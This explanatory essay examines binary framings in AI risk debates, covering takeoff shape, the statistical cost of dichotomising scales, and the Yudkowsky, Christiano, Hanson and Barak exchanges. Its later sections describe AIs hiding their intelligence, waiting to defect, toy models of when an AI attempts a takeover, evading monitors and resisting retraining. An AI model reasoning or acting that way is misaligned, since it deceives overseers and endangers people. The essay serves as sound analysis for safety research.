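# Binary Framings in AI Risk Arguments and Their Effect on Strategy

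## The main pairs, and what is lost when a scale becomes a pair

A binary framing sorts cases into two classes, whether or not the underlying quantity comes in degrees. Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on such framings. People ask whether advanced AI will arrive in a jump or by steps, whether a system is narrow or general, whether it is aligned or misaligned with what humans want, and whether humanity will survive advanced AI. The answers matter for strategy, since a government that expects a jump will prepare differently from one that expects steps. But ability, reliability and harm mostly vary by degrees, and researchers disagree about when dividing them into two classes is a useful simplification and when it leads to bad plans.

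### Four pairs

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Capability jumps in a sharp takeoff and passes through the intermediate levels in a smooth one. Older writing uses "hard" and "soft" instead, and *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, equates those words with "fast" and "slow". But takeoff speed is how much calendar time the takeoff lasts, and a smooth takeoff can still be over quickly. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" for this reason. It warns that policymakers who hear "slow" could confuse the shape of the curve with timelines, which are estimates of when a given level of AI will arrive.

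The Industrial Revolution is the usual example of smooth change. Gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, with no single day on which industrialisation happened. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises a long argument between the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sharp takeoff, and Paul Christiano, who leans towards a smooth one. It also explains why the difference matters for planning. A smooth takeoff gives people time to test AIs slightly weaker than humans and to involve governments. A sharp one gives little warning, so the technical safety work has to be ready beforehand. It could also give the first builder a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all other actors.

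The second pair is narrow and general AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to guide, defines narrow AI as a system built for one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess. A general-purpose system handles a wide variety of tasks, such as drafting a letter and debugging a program in the case of a chatbot. Two further terms belong at the general end of this pair. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the cognitive work people can do, though definitions differ, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task.

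*Defining AI Agents* (2026) grades breadth on a scale instead of splitting it in two. The scale runs from mastery of a single specialty, such as one game, with no transfer even to closely related tasks, to the whole range of human cognitive work. The level just below the top covers a majority of task domains, which is much broader than "narrow" but still not everything. A system's ability also varies across the tasks it can attempt, which AI researchers call jaggedness. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

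Alignment is the degree to which an AI's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend, but in everyday usage people call a system either aligned or misaligned. Neither label describes a chatbot well if it answers most questions honestly but flatters the user on a few, since it isn't hostile but doesn't quite do what anyone intended. People also mean different things by "alignment". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) starts from a very modest sense, in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks users give it, and treats this as only one of several concepts in use. It describes a general system as aligned "to the extent that" it meets a condition, which makes alignment a matter of degree.

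The last pair is catastrophe or survival. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The two sides of the pair overlap, because people can survive a permanent loss of potential. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which deals with scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, notes that the result need not be extinction even if humans can never regain control. Outcomes could range from various dystopias to the complete and permanent marginalization of humanity.

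### Three kinds of break

A two-way description can be right for different reasons. One is that the facts themselves contain a break. Water heated in a pan gets steadily hotter until it reaches its boiling point, where it turns to vapour, with no state in between. Yudkowsky thinks the arrival of transformative AI will be a break of this kind. He compares it to the nuclear bomb. In his view, a country either has one or does not, and no slightly worse bomb comes first as a warning.

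A smooth change can have abrupt consequences. If a bridge is loaded one tonne at a time, the load rises steadily until the bridge collapses. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives an example in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper about it in a third-tier journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. The growth rate never changes, so a plot of the right measure would show nothing unusual in that last year, even though the change would be obvious to anyone living through it.

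In the third case, a doctor sees a patient whose blood pressure is a little high. Blood pressure is continuous, and nothing special happens in the arteries at the guideline cutoff for hypertension. But the doctor must either prescribe or not, so there is a break in the decision. AI developers and regulators try to create such breaks deliberately. Bengio and colleagues, for example, define a risk threshold as a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risks and triggers specific actions when a system exceeds it.

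We need to know which of these breaks each of the four pairs describes, if any, because the answer changes what one should do. Engineers cannot negotiate the load at which a bridge fails. They can only find it and stay well below it, and smooth readings as the load rises do not show that failure is far off. A medical committee can move the line for hypertension next year if the old one led to too many unnecessary prescriptions. Someone who mistakes a line like the committee's for a limit like the bridge's will defend a number that somebody picked for convenience, and the reverse mistake is to treat a real limit as a matter of policy.

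Whether a break is in the facts or only in their consequences depends on the quantity being measured, so that quantity has to be named first. The bridge's collapse is a break only in the consequences if the quantity is tonnes of load, but it is a break in the facts if the quantity is whether the deck is still standing. In much of the argument about whether AI progress is "really" smooth, the two sides are likewise looking at different measures.

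### What a cut costs

Suppose there is no break at all, and someone cuts the scale in two anyway. Statisticians can say quite exactly what that costs.

Suppose a quantity *X* follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a second quantity *Y* rises linearly with *X*, plus some noise, with correlation *r*. Suppose we then replace each value of *X* with a label, +1 if it is above the median and −1 if it is below. The label also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its correlation with *X* is the average of the label times *X*. The label and *X* always have the same sign, so that product is the absolute value of *X*, which averages √(2/π), or about 0.798. The label is related to *Y* only through *X*, so its correlation with *Y* is 0.798*r*.

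The share of the variation in *Y* that one can predict from *X* is the square of the correlation, so it falls to 2/π (about 0.637) of its original value, a loss of about 36%.

In *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) drew 50 simulated cases from a population with a true correlation of 0.40. The sample correlation was 0.30, which was statistically significant. After a split at the median, it fell to 0.21, which was not. A researcher who had made the split would have reported finding no relationship, although there was one. The split reduced the power to detect an effect by as much as discarding 18 of the 50 cases would have.

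Other cuts do worse. The table shows what becomes of a true correlation of 0.40.

| What gets cut | Correlation left | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 16% |
| One variable, at the median | 0.32 | 10% |
| One variable, top tenth against the rest | 0.23 | 5% |
| Both variables, at the median | 0.26 | 7% |

The third row comes from MacCallum and colleagues' general formula, which multiplies the correlation by *h*/√(*pq*), where *p* and *q* are the shares of cases on either side of the cut and *h* is the height of the bell curve at the cut. This row matters because AI arguments seldom cut a scale at its middle. "Superintelligent or not" cuts far out in the tail, so it puts the weakest chatbot in the same class as a system just short of superintelligence. The last row matters because many AI arguments cut two scales, as in the claim that a sharp takeoff means catastrophe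 and a smooth one means survival.

Splitting two scales into high and low can also create a spurious effect. MacCallum and colleagues built a data set with two correlated predictors, only the first of which had any bearing on the outcome once both were taken into account. Regression on the full scales gave the second predictor a weight of zero, but when they split both at the median, it looked significant. The high and low labels discard the variation in the first predictor within each half, and because the second is correlated with that variation, it appears to explain some of the outcome. Takeoff speed and smoothness could easily be such a pair. If only one of them affects how dangerous a takeoff is, people who debate in terms of "fast" and "slow", "sharp" and "smooth" may well attribute some of the danger to the other.

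This arithmetic doesn't apply directly to the takeoff, which will happen once and so has no sample to correlate. It measures how much of a scale's information survives in a label, assuming normal distributions and straight-line relations. The three kinds of break violate the straight-line assumption. If *Y* is "the bridge stands", for example, there is a sudden drop at the failing load. A label that marks the failing load keeps nearly everything worth knowing, while one that marks the median load keeps much less and hides the drop. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) lists this among the harms of splitting medical data, because two groups conceal any bend in the relation between a measurement and a patient's outcome. It also points out that patients just either side of the line look very different when they are very similar.

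MacCallum and colleagues allow two possible defences of splitting a scale in two. Either the discarded detail was only measurement error around a true two-way split, or it was real, but the split brings some benefit that makes up for losing it. The second defence is often about decisions, and Altman and Royston accept it for the clinic, where they find it helpful to label a patient "hypertensive", but reject it for the analysis of research data. As a compromise, they mention using four or five groups instead of two, which can make the loss of information quite small.

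### How people sort evidence

People also make these cuts unprompted. The psychologists Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil tested this in "The Binary Bias" (2018), which included six studies according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information*. In one study, 605 people each read 17 claims about how two things were related, such as whether a new medication affected hunger. The claims varied in both strength and direction. One group of scientists might find that the drug made hunger twice as likely, while another might find that it made hunger four times less likely. Participants then summed up the evidence with a rating.

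Fisher and Keil expected people to rely on an "imbalance score", the number of claims on one side minus the number on the other, with weak and strong claims counting the same. The ratings followed that score, though the first claim also influenced them. Further studies found the same pattern with bar charts, pie charts and dot plots, and with ordinary material such as menu prices and factories' carbon emissions.

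A correlation with the imbalance score would not prove much by itself, since the side with more claims will often have the stronger total. JD Supra's *Understand the Binary Bias*, a commentary for trial lawyers, describes a more telling design. Fisher and Keil made up sets of data with the same average, some top-heavy and some bottom-heavy, and people's estimates of the average shifted with the shape. For example, the scores 4, 4 and 1 average 3, and so do 2, 2 and 5, but anyone who only counts scores above and below 3 will think the first set is better.

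It is less clear how strong this habit is. *Seeing Stars* (Fisher, Newman and Dhar, 2018) found that shoppers sort customer ratings into good and bad and do not distinguish enough between a 4 and a 5, or between a 1 and a 2. *Weighting ratings* (Ocean, 2023) found something similar in two separate experiments, in which people treated all ratings of three stars or more as about equally favourable. But people still relied most on the mean rating when judging how good a product was, and this reliance was hard to change. So they lost some of the scale's detail but still used the scale. None of these experiments asked about AI, and a specialist who has spent years on takeoff models may do better than someone skimming reviews. Still, the results are a reason not to treat the popularity of a two-way description as evidence that the world has two parts. They also suggest that people may count the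 arguments for and against a danger without asking how strong each one is.

### The fallacy of gray

It is possible to learn this lesson too well. Yudkowsky in 2008 gave the name "fallacy of gray" to the step from "nothing is purely black or white" to "so everything is the same gray". Someone who reasons this way has given up a two-colour picture for a one-colour picture, which is worse. (In the terms of the calculation above, a label with two values keeps about 64% of the explained variance. A label with one value keeps none.)

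He points out that it is uncertain that the Sun is mostly hydrogen and helium, and also uncertain that the Moon is made of green cheese, but to very different degrees. Similarly, Gandhi and Stalin were both imperfect, but not equally so. In practice, this means a problem may be well worth reducing even if nobody can eliminate it.

In arguments about AI, it is easy to commit the fallacy of concluding that calling a system "misaligned" is uninformative because no system does exactly what its makers intend, or that AI needs no special attention because every technology carries some risk. Both premises are true, but neither conclusion follows. A chatbot that flatters one user in a thousand and one that flatters every second user are both imperfectly aligned, but a company could easily decide which to release.

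## The case for a sharp line

Even if black-and-white thinking is a bad habit, AI risk may still involve a sharp line. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued for one since about 2006. His case has two versions, which people on both sides often conflate. The first is that AI's capabilities will at some point jump from unimpressive to overwhelming. The second is that AI will at some point become able to kill everyone, and after that nobody can correct a fatal mistake, however gradually the ability arrived. Smooth progress is strong evidence against the first version but much weaker evidence against the second.

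### A jump in capability

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts, now collected in a book with contributions from colleagues. Hanson expected an AI revolution to take decades, as the industrial one did. Yudkowsky expected the whole transition to superintelligence to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

His main reason was recursive self-improvement. An AI that is good at AI research can build a better AI, which is then better at AI research, and so on. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes his answer to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected transistor density to go on doubling every year and a half even after superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky's point was that a year and a half is how long the job takes human brains. Minds running a million times faster would do a year's thinking in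 31 seconds, and would get from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in about 21 hours. If thinking were the only input, the doubling time would fall to 47 seconds. (It isn't the only input, and Yudkowsky expects AIs to gain more from thinking better than from thinking faster.)

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated this as a question about returns on reinvestment. Suppose that one unit of improvement lets an AI find *r* further units, which let it find *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the process dies out after a total of 1/(1 − *r*) units, which is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *r* reaches 1, the total has no limit, so there is a sharp break at 1 even if *r* rises gradually.

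Paul Christiano answered that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is great at it. In this sum, a company at *r* = 0.9 already gets ten units of progress for every one it pays for, and people would notice. How much warning they get depends on how long *r* stays between 0.9 and 1, which can't be determined from the sum. Yudkowsky looked to human ancestry for evidence on returns. According to *New report*, the post announcing his paper, the growth of hominid brains suggests that each addition to brain size was worth more than the last, presumably because the wiring was improving too.

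The step from chimpanzee to human is also his best-known example of a jump. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and not much changed. It roughly quadrupled again from chimpanzee to human, and the result was mathematics, guns and spaceships. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-2. Perhaps most increases of that kind will bring ordinary improvements, until one brings a jump.

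Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has no sales department, and whose sales leap from nothing to millions the day it opens one. AI companies, by contrast, will make any easy change that makes their products more useful, so they shouldn't leave this kind of potential unused. Yudkowsky answered that nobody selected humans for building nuclear plants either, yet brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be general enough to do it. He granted that progress should look somewhat different when engineers aim for generality, but he saw no reason to assume a convenient stage at which AI has most of the depth, in most domains, and a tenth of the impact.

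His remaining argument is that AI may lack one last component. The Wright brothers built the first plane that flew at all, rather than taking one that couldn't fly and giving it four times the wingspan. Yudkowsky thinks the first transformative AI will likewise come from somebody discovering how to make machines truly intelligent, not from adding parameters to an existing model.

Christiano can match these examples with chess engines, ships and computers, all of which improved gradually. Yudkowsky can answer with Go. *The Problem*, a later statement of MIRI's position, says that Go AIs spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them. These examples show that technologies sometimes improve suddenly, but not how likely AI is to do so. Yudkowsky concluded in 2013 that the available analogies contradict one another, and he has since conceded some points about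 the pace of progress.

He also had an argument that doesn't depend on a jump in ability. Suppose an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it suspects that it would need 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best strategy is to lie low for a year, and perhaps to pretend to be less intelligent than it is. People watching would see little happen, and then a catastrophe, even though the AI's ability rose smoothly.

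### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, built their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) around the line between Before, when AI could not kill everyone if it tried, and After, when it could. They explain the distinction most fully in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement.

Developers have to do their testing Before, because a failed test After would leave nobody to learn from it. But the alignment has to hold After, so safety depends on whether the test results carry over. Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to doubt that they will. An AI that knows it can't take over behaves well partly because it has nothing to gain by behaving badly. Its successor will be able to take over, which no AI in any test really could.

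They ask the reader to imagine making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of the country. As a precaution, Bob first serves as mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and refuse him the job. Bob never gets the chance to order the army to intimidate parliament, so nobody finds out whether he would. The trial can rule Bob out if he robs the town, but it only catches him if he is too greedy or too foolish to wait for real power. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) makes the same point with money, arguing that lending someone ten dollars is a poor way to learn whether to trust them with a billion.

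An obvious remedy is for developers to trick an AI into believing it is in a position to take over, and train it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI that falls for this is less capable than the one they are worried about. An AI that is told it has a weapon also differs from one that built the weapon and understands in detail how it works.

Developers might instead read the AI's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That prediction would rest on a theory of how the AI thinks, which nobody could have tested in that situation. The AI's thinking may also change a good deal as it becomes superintelligent, and it may build successors that work differently inside. Having several superintelligences police one another doesn't remove the difficulty, because that scheme would also have to work the first time.

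Space probes are the main engineering analogy. NASA's Mars Observer cost $813 million and flew for eleven months before controllers lost contact, three days short of Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics and had experience from earlier missions, but no chamber on Earth could reproduce eleven months of weightless leaking. Viking 1 illustrates a different problem. Its designers had foreseen that it might need repairs on Mars, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and controllers could no longer send a correction.

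Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers can get such things right (Viking 1 had already worked on Mars for six years), but they add that those engineers had strong theories and AI developers don't. Even a strong theory can fail outside the range where it was tested. Newton's mechanics had an enormous record of success and one or two small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. Someone who used it to send a package to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss.

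A lost probe shows that good tests can miss something fatal, but estimating how often alignment would fail to carry over would require evidence about AI systems themselves.

### A toy model of the incentive to defect

A toy model with illustrative numbers makes it easier to see what the argument assumes. Suppose an AI puts a value of 1 on a successful takeover, 0 on a failed one and 0.3 on continuing to comply. If its chance of success is *p*, the expected value of trying is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0, which equals *p*. So the AI attempts a takeover when *p* exceeds 0.3 and otherwise complies.

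Suppose the AI's chance of success, *p*, starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month. For thirty months the AI complies, and in the thirty-first it tries to take over. Its behaviour changes abruptly even though its chance of success rises steadily. Nobody could have predicted the attempt from the thirty months of compliance alone, because an AI that valued compliance at 2 would have produced the same record and would never try, whatever its chances.

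This is a small-scale version of the Before and After argument. The AI tries as soon as its chance of success passes 30%, though, so the attempt has almost a 70% chance of failing. People might still get a warning if they notice the attempt and survive it.

Now suppose twelve AIs value compliance at 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.60. Each tries once, when *p* passes the value it places on compliance, and the results are independent.

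| *p* has just passed | Tries so far if all twelve value compliance at 0.3 | Tries so far if their values vary | Chance that all the tries in the varied group failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 2 | 86% |
| 20% | 0 | 4 | 58% |
| 30% | 12 | 6 | 31% |
| 60% | 12 | 12 | 0.6% |

In the varied group, the AI that cares least about compliance goes first and fails 95% of the time. By the time *p* passes 20%, there is a better than even chance that people have four failed takeovers to study and no successful one. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, expects real failures to grow in roughly this way. But if people carry on as before after each failure, one of the twelve will almost certainly succeed, as the last row shows.

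Which of these results applies depends partly on how similar the AIs are. Twelve copies of one model would probably value compliance equally and act together. It also depends on how accurately the AIs judge their chances, since one that overestimates them will try early and probably fail.

The risk of being replaced also affects how long an AI would wait before it tries. Suppose an AI cares only about eventual success, and each month there is a probability *q* that its developer replaces it, which ends its chances. Waiting a month changes its chance of success from *p* to (1 − *q*)(*p* + 0.01), which is an improvement as long as *p* is below 0.01(1 − *q*)/*q*. If *q* is 1%, the AI waits until it is 99% sure of winning. If *q* is 17%, which means an average working life of about six months, it tries at about 5%. An AI that is satisfied if a successor with the same aims takes over instead loses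 nothing by being replaced, so it can wait.

Finally, the timing of the attempts depends on how fast *p* rises. If *p* rises by one percentage point a month, the first AI tries 55 months before the last. If a single new model took *p* from 4% to 65%, all twelve would try at once, each with a good chance of winning. A sudden change in behaviour doesn't require a jump in capability, but a jump could skip the whole range in which AIs try and fail.

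### Does the argument need a jump?

Clara Collier argued in *More Was Possible*, her review of the book for *Asterisk*, that its case depends on a fast takeoff. She wrote that fast takeoff was a key part of MIRI's earlier case, but the book gives it only two sentences in the introduction. She thought the book still needs it to support the claim that humanity gets only one shot. In her reading, that claim assumes today's AIs are too different from superintelligence to teach us anything about it. If progress is continuous, even if it's fairly fast, she thought we would get more than one shot. Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, but Collier was not persuaded.

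*Contra Collier on IABIED* goes through the book's main claims and finds that none of them depends on an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway self-improvement. Sable, the AI in the book's takeover story, can't improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity. The reply compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. All our past experience with spacecraft is relevant, but we still get only one attempt at deflecting the asteroid, because a miss kills everyone. That would be true even if it were much like other asteroids. On this view, slow progress is welcome because people can learn from failures on weaker systems. However, those failures are practice at a related and probably easier task, so they don't give us extra attempts at the real one.

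In the comments under the reply, Collier conceded that she had put her point about an intelligence explosion in its most extreme form, and that this was inaccurate. She still held that the book's scenario needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it, because Yudkowsky and Soares set out to establish with certainty that no current plan can work. She would agree that the risk of everyone dying is unacceptably high, but she rejects their stronger claim because she thinks gradual progress gives humanity a real chance.

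She also questioned whether there is any fixed level of intelligence at which an AI can take over the world. An AI might outdo human experts across a wide range of abilities and still be unable to take over alone, for instance because biological weapons require slow laboratory work. The outcome would then depend on how people, and other AIs working with them, respond. In the toy model, *p* depends on both the AI and its surroundings, so better defences can keep *p* low while the AI improves.

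Much of the remaining exchange was about Sable. Collier reads the story as one in which Sable wakes up overnight with a new ability and desire to escape. Another commenter answered that Sable has the same general abilities as before, only more of them, and that the book itself mentions AIs from 2024 that had thoughts about avoiding retraining. He also corrected her claim that Sable invents a non-human way of reasoning overnight, since its engineers had already built it to reason in something other than human language. A third commenter thought a corrected version of her point would still stand, because Sable does develop a new way of thinking that raises its abilities and defeats its monitors at the same time. The story probably can't settle much, since Yudkowsky and Soares describe it in *Resources for Part II* as one of many ways things could go, not as a prediction.

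Like Collier, Kraus (2025) found a gap here. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, he wrote that the book doesn't make clear why there should be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones powerful enough to be a point of no return. He guessed that the unstated reason might be a jump like the one from chimpanzee to human.

The reply's logic seems right. If AI ever becomes able to kill everyone, there is a first time that alignment must hold against that ability, no matter how smoothly the ability grew. But getting from "one shot" to "everyone dies" also requires the premise that what people learn Before will almost certainly fall short, which is harder to believe if progress is slow and smooth. Collier's narrower claim is therefore a good objection to the book's confidence, though that confidence could be justified without a sudden jump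 in ability if what works in tests transfers poorly to reality.

Christiano had earlier accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims, that alignment has to work on the first critical try and that nobody can learn anything about it beforehand. In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky disowns the second claim. He grants that earlier probes taught NASA a great deal and says that Mars Observer would have failed sooner without them. But he insists that NASA hadn't learned enough, and that the change from testable AI to superintelligence will be far larger than the change from a test chamber to space. Some commenters pointed out that this leaves a disagreement about quantity. Sam Marks, for example, accepts that there will be critical tries, but thinks that work on weaker AIs can substantially change the odds of surviving them. He and others noted that the essay doesn't specify how much of that work would carry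 over.

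## The case for degrees

How much people can learn from weaker AIs depends partly on how many there will be and how closely each resembles the next. Gradualists expect a long series of small steps, taken by many groups. But they disagree about how quickly the steps will come, so they favor quite different policies.

### Many small insights

In one of the 2008 posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Robin Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools for improving its other tools. It keeps the best versions to itself and plans to continue until it can dominate most industries. Hanson thought the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But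 the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even a look at modern software would have saved it, because most tools need thousands of small insights before they work well, and those usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson later made the same argument about intelligence, which he sees as a name for being good at many mental tasks, each relying on many specialised modules. He thinks it is a mistake to picture one project inventing superintelligence. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might similarly have pictured a blacksmith forging it, but industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. A single project would have to improve software faster than the rest of the world combined, even though everyone else could also use good software to write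 better software.

Hanson accepts that some change is sudden. In a 2011 debate with Yudkowsky, he named three occasions when growth sped up a hundredfold or more within a short time: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. The advantage of going first shrank from each to the next. Humans displaced their rivals completely. Farming spread about half through farmers taking territory and half through their neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained something from industrialising early, but it didn't take over the world. Hanson attributed this trend mainly to information leaking more easily. His claim is about how far ahead one group can get, so it is compatible with a very sudden change in the whole economy.

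Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of factors that make a winner's lead larger or smaller, and added how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over and Engelbart didn't. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood this factor and didn't see why early wins would help AIs more than they help human teams of toolmakers. A few months earlier, Hanson had argued that an AI able to rewrite itself needn't have the wisdom to do it usefully.

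Three transitions are too few to settle this, and Hanson's argument also depends on conditions that can change. If an AI company stopped publishing and kept its best model for its own use, less would leak and its lead could grow. Hanson advised people who fear a single winner to encourage whatever narrows the gap, such as shared standards. He called a local explosion, in which one small project overtakes the world, a small chance that somebody should be working on. Otherwise, he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, people should usually wait until a problem shows itself in a substantial form, because resources saved now will go further later. According to AI Impacts, he would change his view of intelligence if he saw examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. Evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate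 brains would influence him in particular.

### Merely very powerful AI

Paul Christiano took up the gradualist case in a 2018 post, "Takeoff Speeds". *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that machine learning had by then advanced much faster than brain uploading, which Hanson had expected to produce the first AIs. Christiano also thought Hanson's more detailed claims, that intelligence is messy and has many parts, distracted from the strongest part of the argument.

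Christiano argues that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have a slightly worse one. That AI will still transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power, so the incredibly powerful AI will arrive in a world already in upheaval. He expects the slightly worse AI to come first because developers are always trying to make their systems as useful as possible. They face trade-offs, for example between a system's speed and the range of things it can do, and he expects the best available combinations to improve gradually.

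A slow takeoff, in Christiano's sense, means that AI has large effects before superintelligence, and he expected the takeoff to last only a few years. He concluded that it would become obvious in advance that AI was going to transform the world. Researchers would have some time to try different approaches to safety, and policymakers would have some time to respond, but they could easily fail unless they prepared beforehand. He also thought that many people were preparing for the wrong world, one that looked like 2018 except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

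Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, and he didn't claim that a slow one would be easier to survive. A reader pointed out that the first safe AI in a fast takeoff only has to stop unsafe ones from being built, whereas in a slow takeoff it may have to compete with unsafe ones already in use. Christiano agreed that neither case was strictly easier. He recommended looking for plans that work in several simple scenarios, because the real one will be messier than any of them.

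In 2021 Yudkowsky disputed the second step of the argument. He said a forerunner can have 95% of the technology without even 10% of the effect, and asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. The example is a little too favourable to him, because a slightly worse online shop loses its customers to the better one, while a slightly worse AI that arrives a year earlier has no better competitor yet. His point about obstacles outside the technology is stronger. An AI that cuts the time to design a vaccine from a day to an hour changes very little if most of the delay is bureaucratic.

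He also doubted that upheaval would make people act sensibly. Covid came in fairly predictable waves, yet rich countries that had most of their own vaccines didn't rush to build more factories. This weakens Christiano's strategy, which depends on people using the warning, but not the forecast it is based on.

### "Binary" and "continuous"

Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's book on gradualist grounds in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (Barak, 2025). His main objection was that their viewpoint is "binary" on three distinctions and that reality is much more continuous.

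One binary framing separates systems that people craft from systems that they grow. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers don't know how to align AIs because they grow them, and nobody can interpret the numbers inside. Barak replied that Microsoft Windows is partly grown too. Its tens of millions of lines of code built up over decades, and people still discover security holes because nobody fully understands it. Microsoft can shape it anyway. He also thinks developers have far more control over a chatbot than parents have over a child. ChatGPT sometimes gives a wrong answer, but it doesn't reject its developers' plans for it, as a child might by choosing art over medical school. The Windows comparison shows that people can shape things they don't fully understand. But Microsoft can repair security holes after people find them, while Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly worried about a failure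 that nobody could repair.

Barak also objects to a hard distinction between current AI and superintelligence. He says growth has been exponential but continuous, and different skills pass the human level at different times, so there will be no single moment when AI becomes superhuman. In the book, Sable becomes dangerous during a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. Such a run adds little to the earlier training, so Barak doesn't believe that an alignment technique could work one day and fail completely after it. A commenter answered that models often look good under light optimisation and go wrong under heavier optimisation. Barak agreed that things can get worse with scale, but expected developers to be able to see it happening.

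Last, he disputes the idea that AI is either too weak to help with alignment research or too dangerous to trust with it. If ability grows by degrees, there should be a period when AIs can do useful safety work but can't take over. People with AI assistance would also be getting better at defending themselves. However, we can't infer from gradual growth alone whether that period will last ten years or ten weeks.

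### Would the failures show?

Barak expects several companies to produce a sequence of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and given somewhat more responsibility. He adapted the book's story of Bob, the mock dictator. In practice, he said, there would be many Bobs, who would start as interns, go on to manage teams, and perhaps run a real town and then a province. For the story to end as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly, despite making mistakes in everything else he does.

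An early model would also have to develop aims of its own, care only about taking over the world, and identify with future models closely enough to wait for them to act. Barak considers this logically possible but highly unlikely. He expects a tendency to pursue covert goals to change gradually between models and to do visible harm long before it could kill everyone. With many copies running at once, some would probably get caught.

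Yudkowsky answered that moving continuously from Before to After "does not change the need to generalize across them." Another commenter agreed that the two conditions differ but questioned whether they differ in ways that matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The argument is too abstract to establish whether alignment is more like that machine or a space probe.

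One critic thought Barak was saying that experience with problems A, B and C would help with a separate problem D, an AI that tries to take over once it can. Barak preferred to describe a long list of similar problems, in which people only ever have to get from the first *n* problems to the next one.

An example with made-up numbers shows when this would help. Suppose twenty releases separate a harmless AI from one that could take over. At each release, training has a 5% chance of giving the model a hidden tendency to pursue its own goals, if it doesn't already have one. The tendency then passes to every later model until the developers notice and remove it.

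| Chance of noticing the tendency before each release | Chance that the twentieth model has it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 50% for ten releases, then 0% | 43% |

The steps are equally small in all three rows. They make the last model much safer only if the developers can keep noticing what has gone wrong. Even then, a 5% chance of a hidden tendency is high for a model that could take over.

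The last row resembles a case that another commenter put to Barak. Suppose that AIs above some level of ability can reliably hide their intentions, and that takeover only becomes possible at a much higher level. Researchers can then study only the AIs that are bad at hiding, which may differ from the others in important ways. When a model stops misbehaving, they also can't be sure whether they have removed its bad intentions or taught it to conceal them. Barak agreed that this is among the harder things to study, but he still thought researchers could get useful insights from current models, even if they learned that the problem was getting worse.

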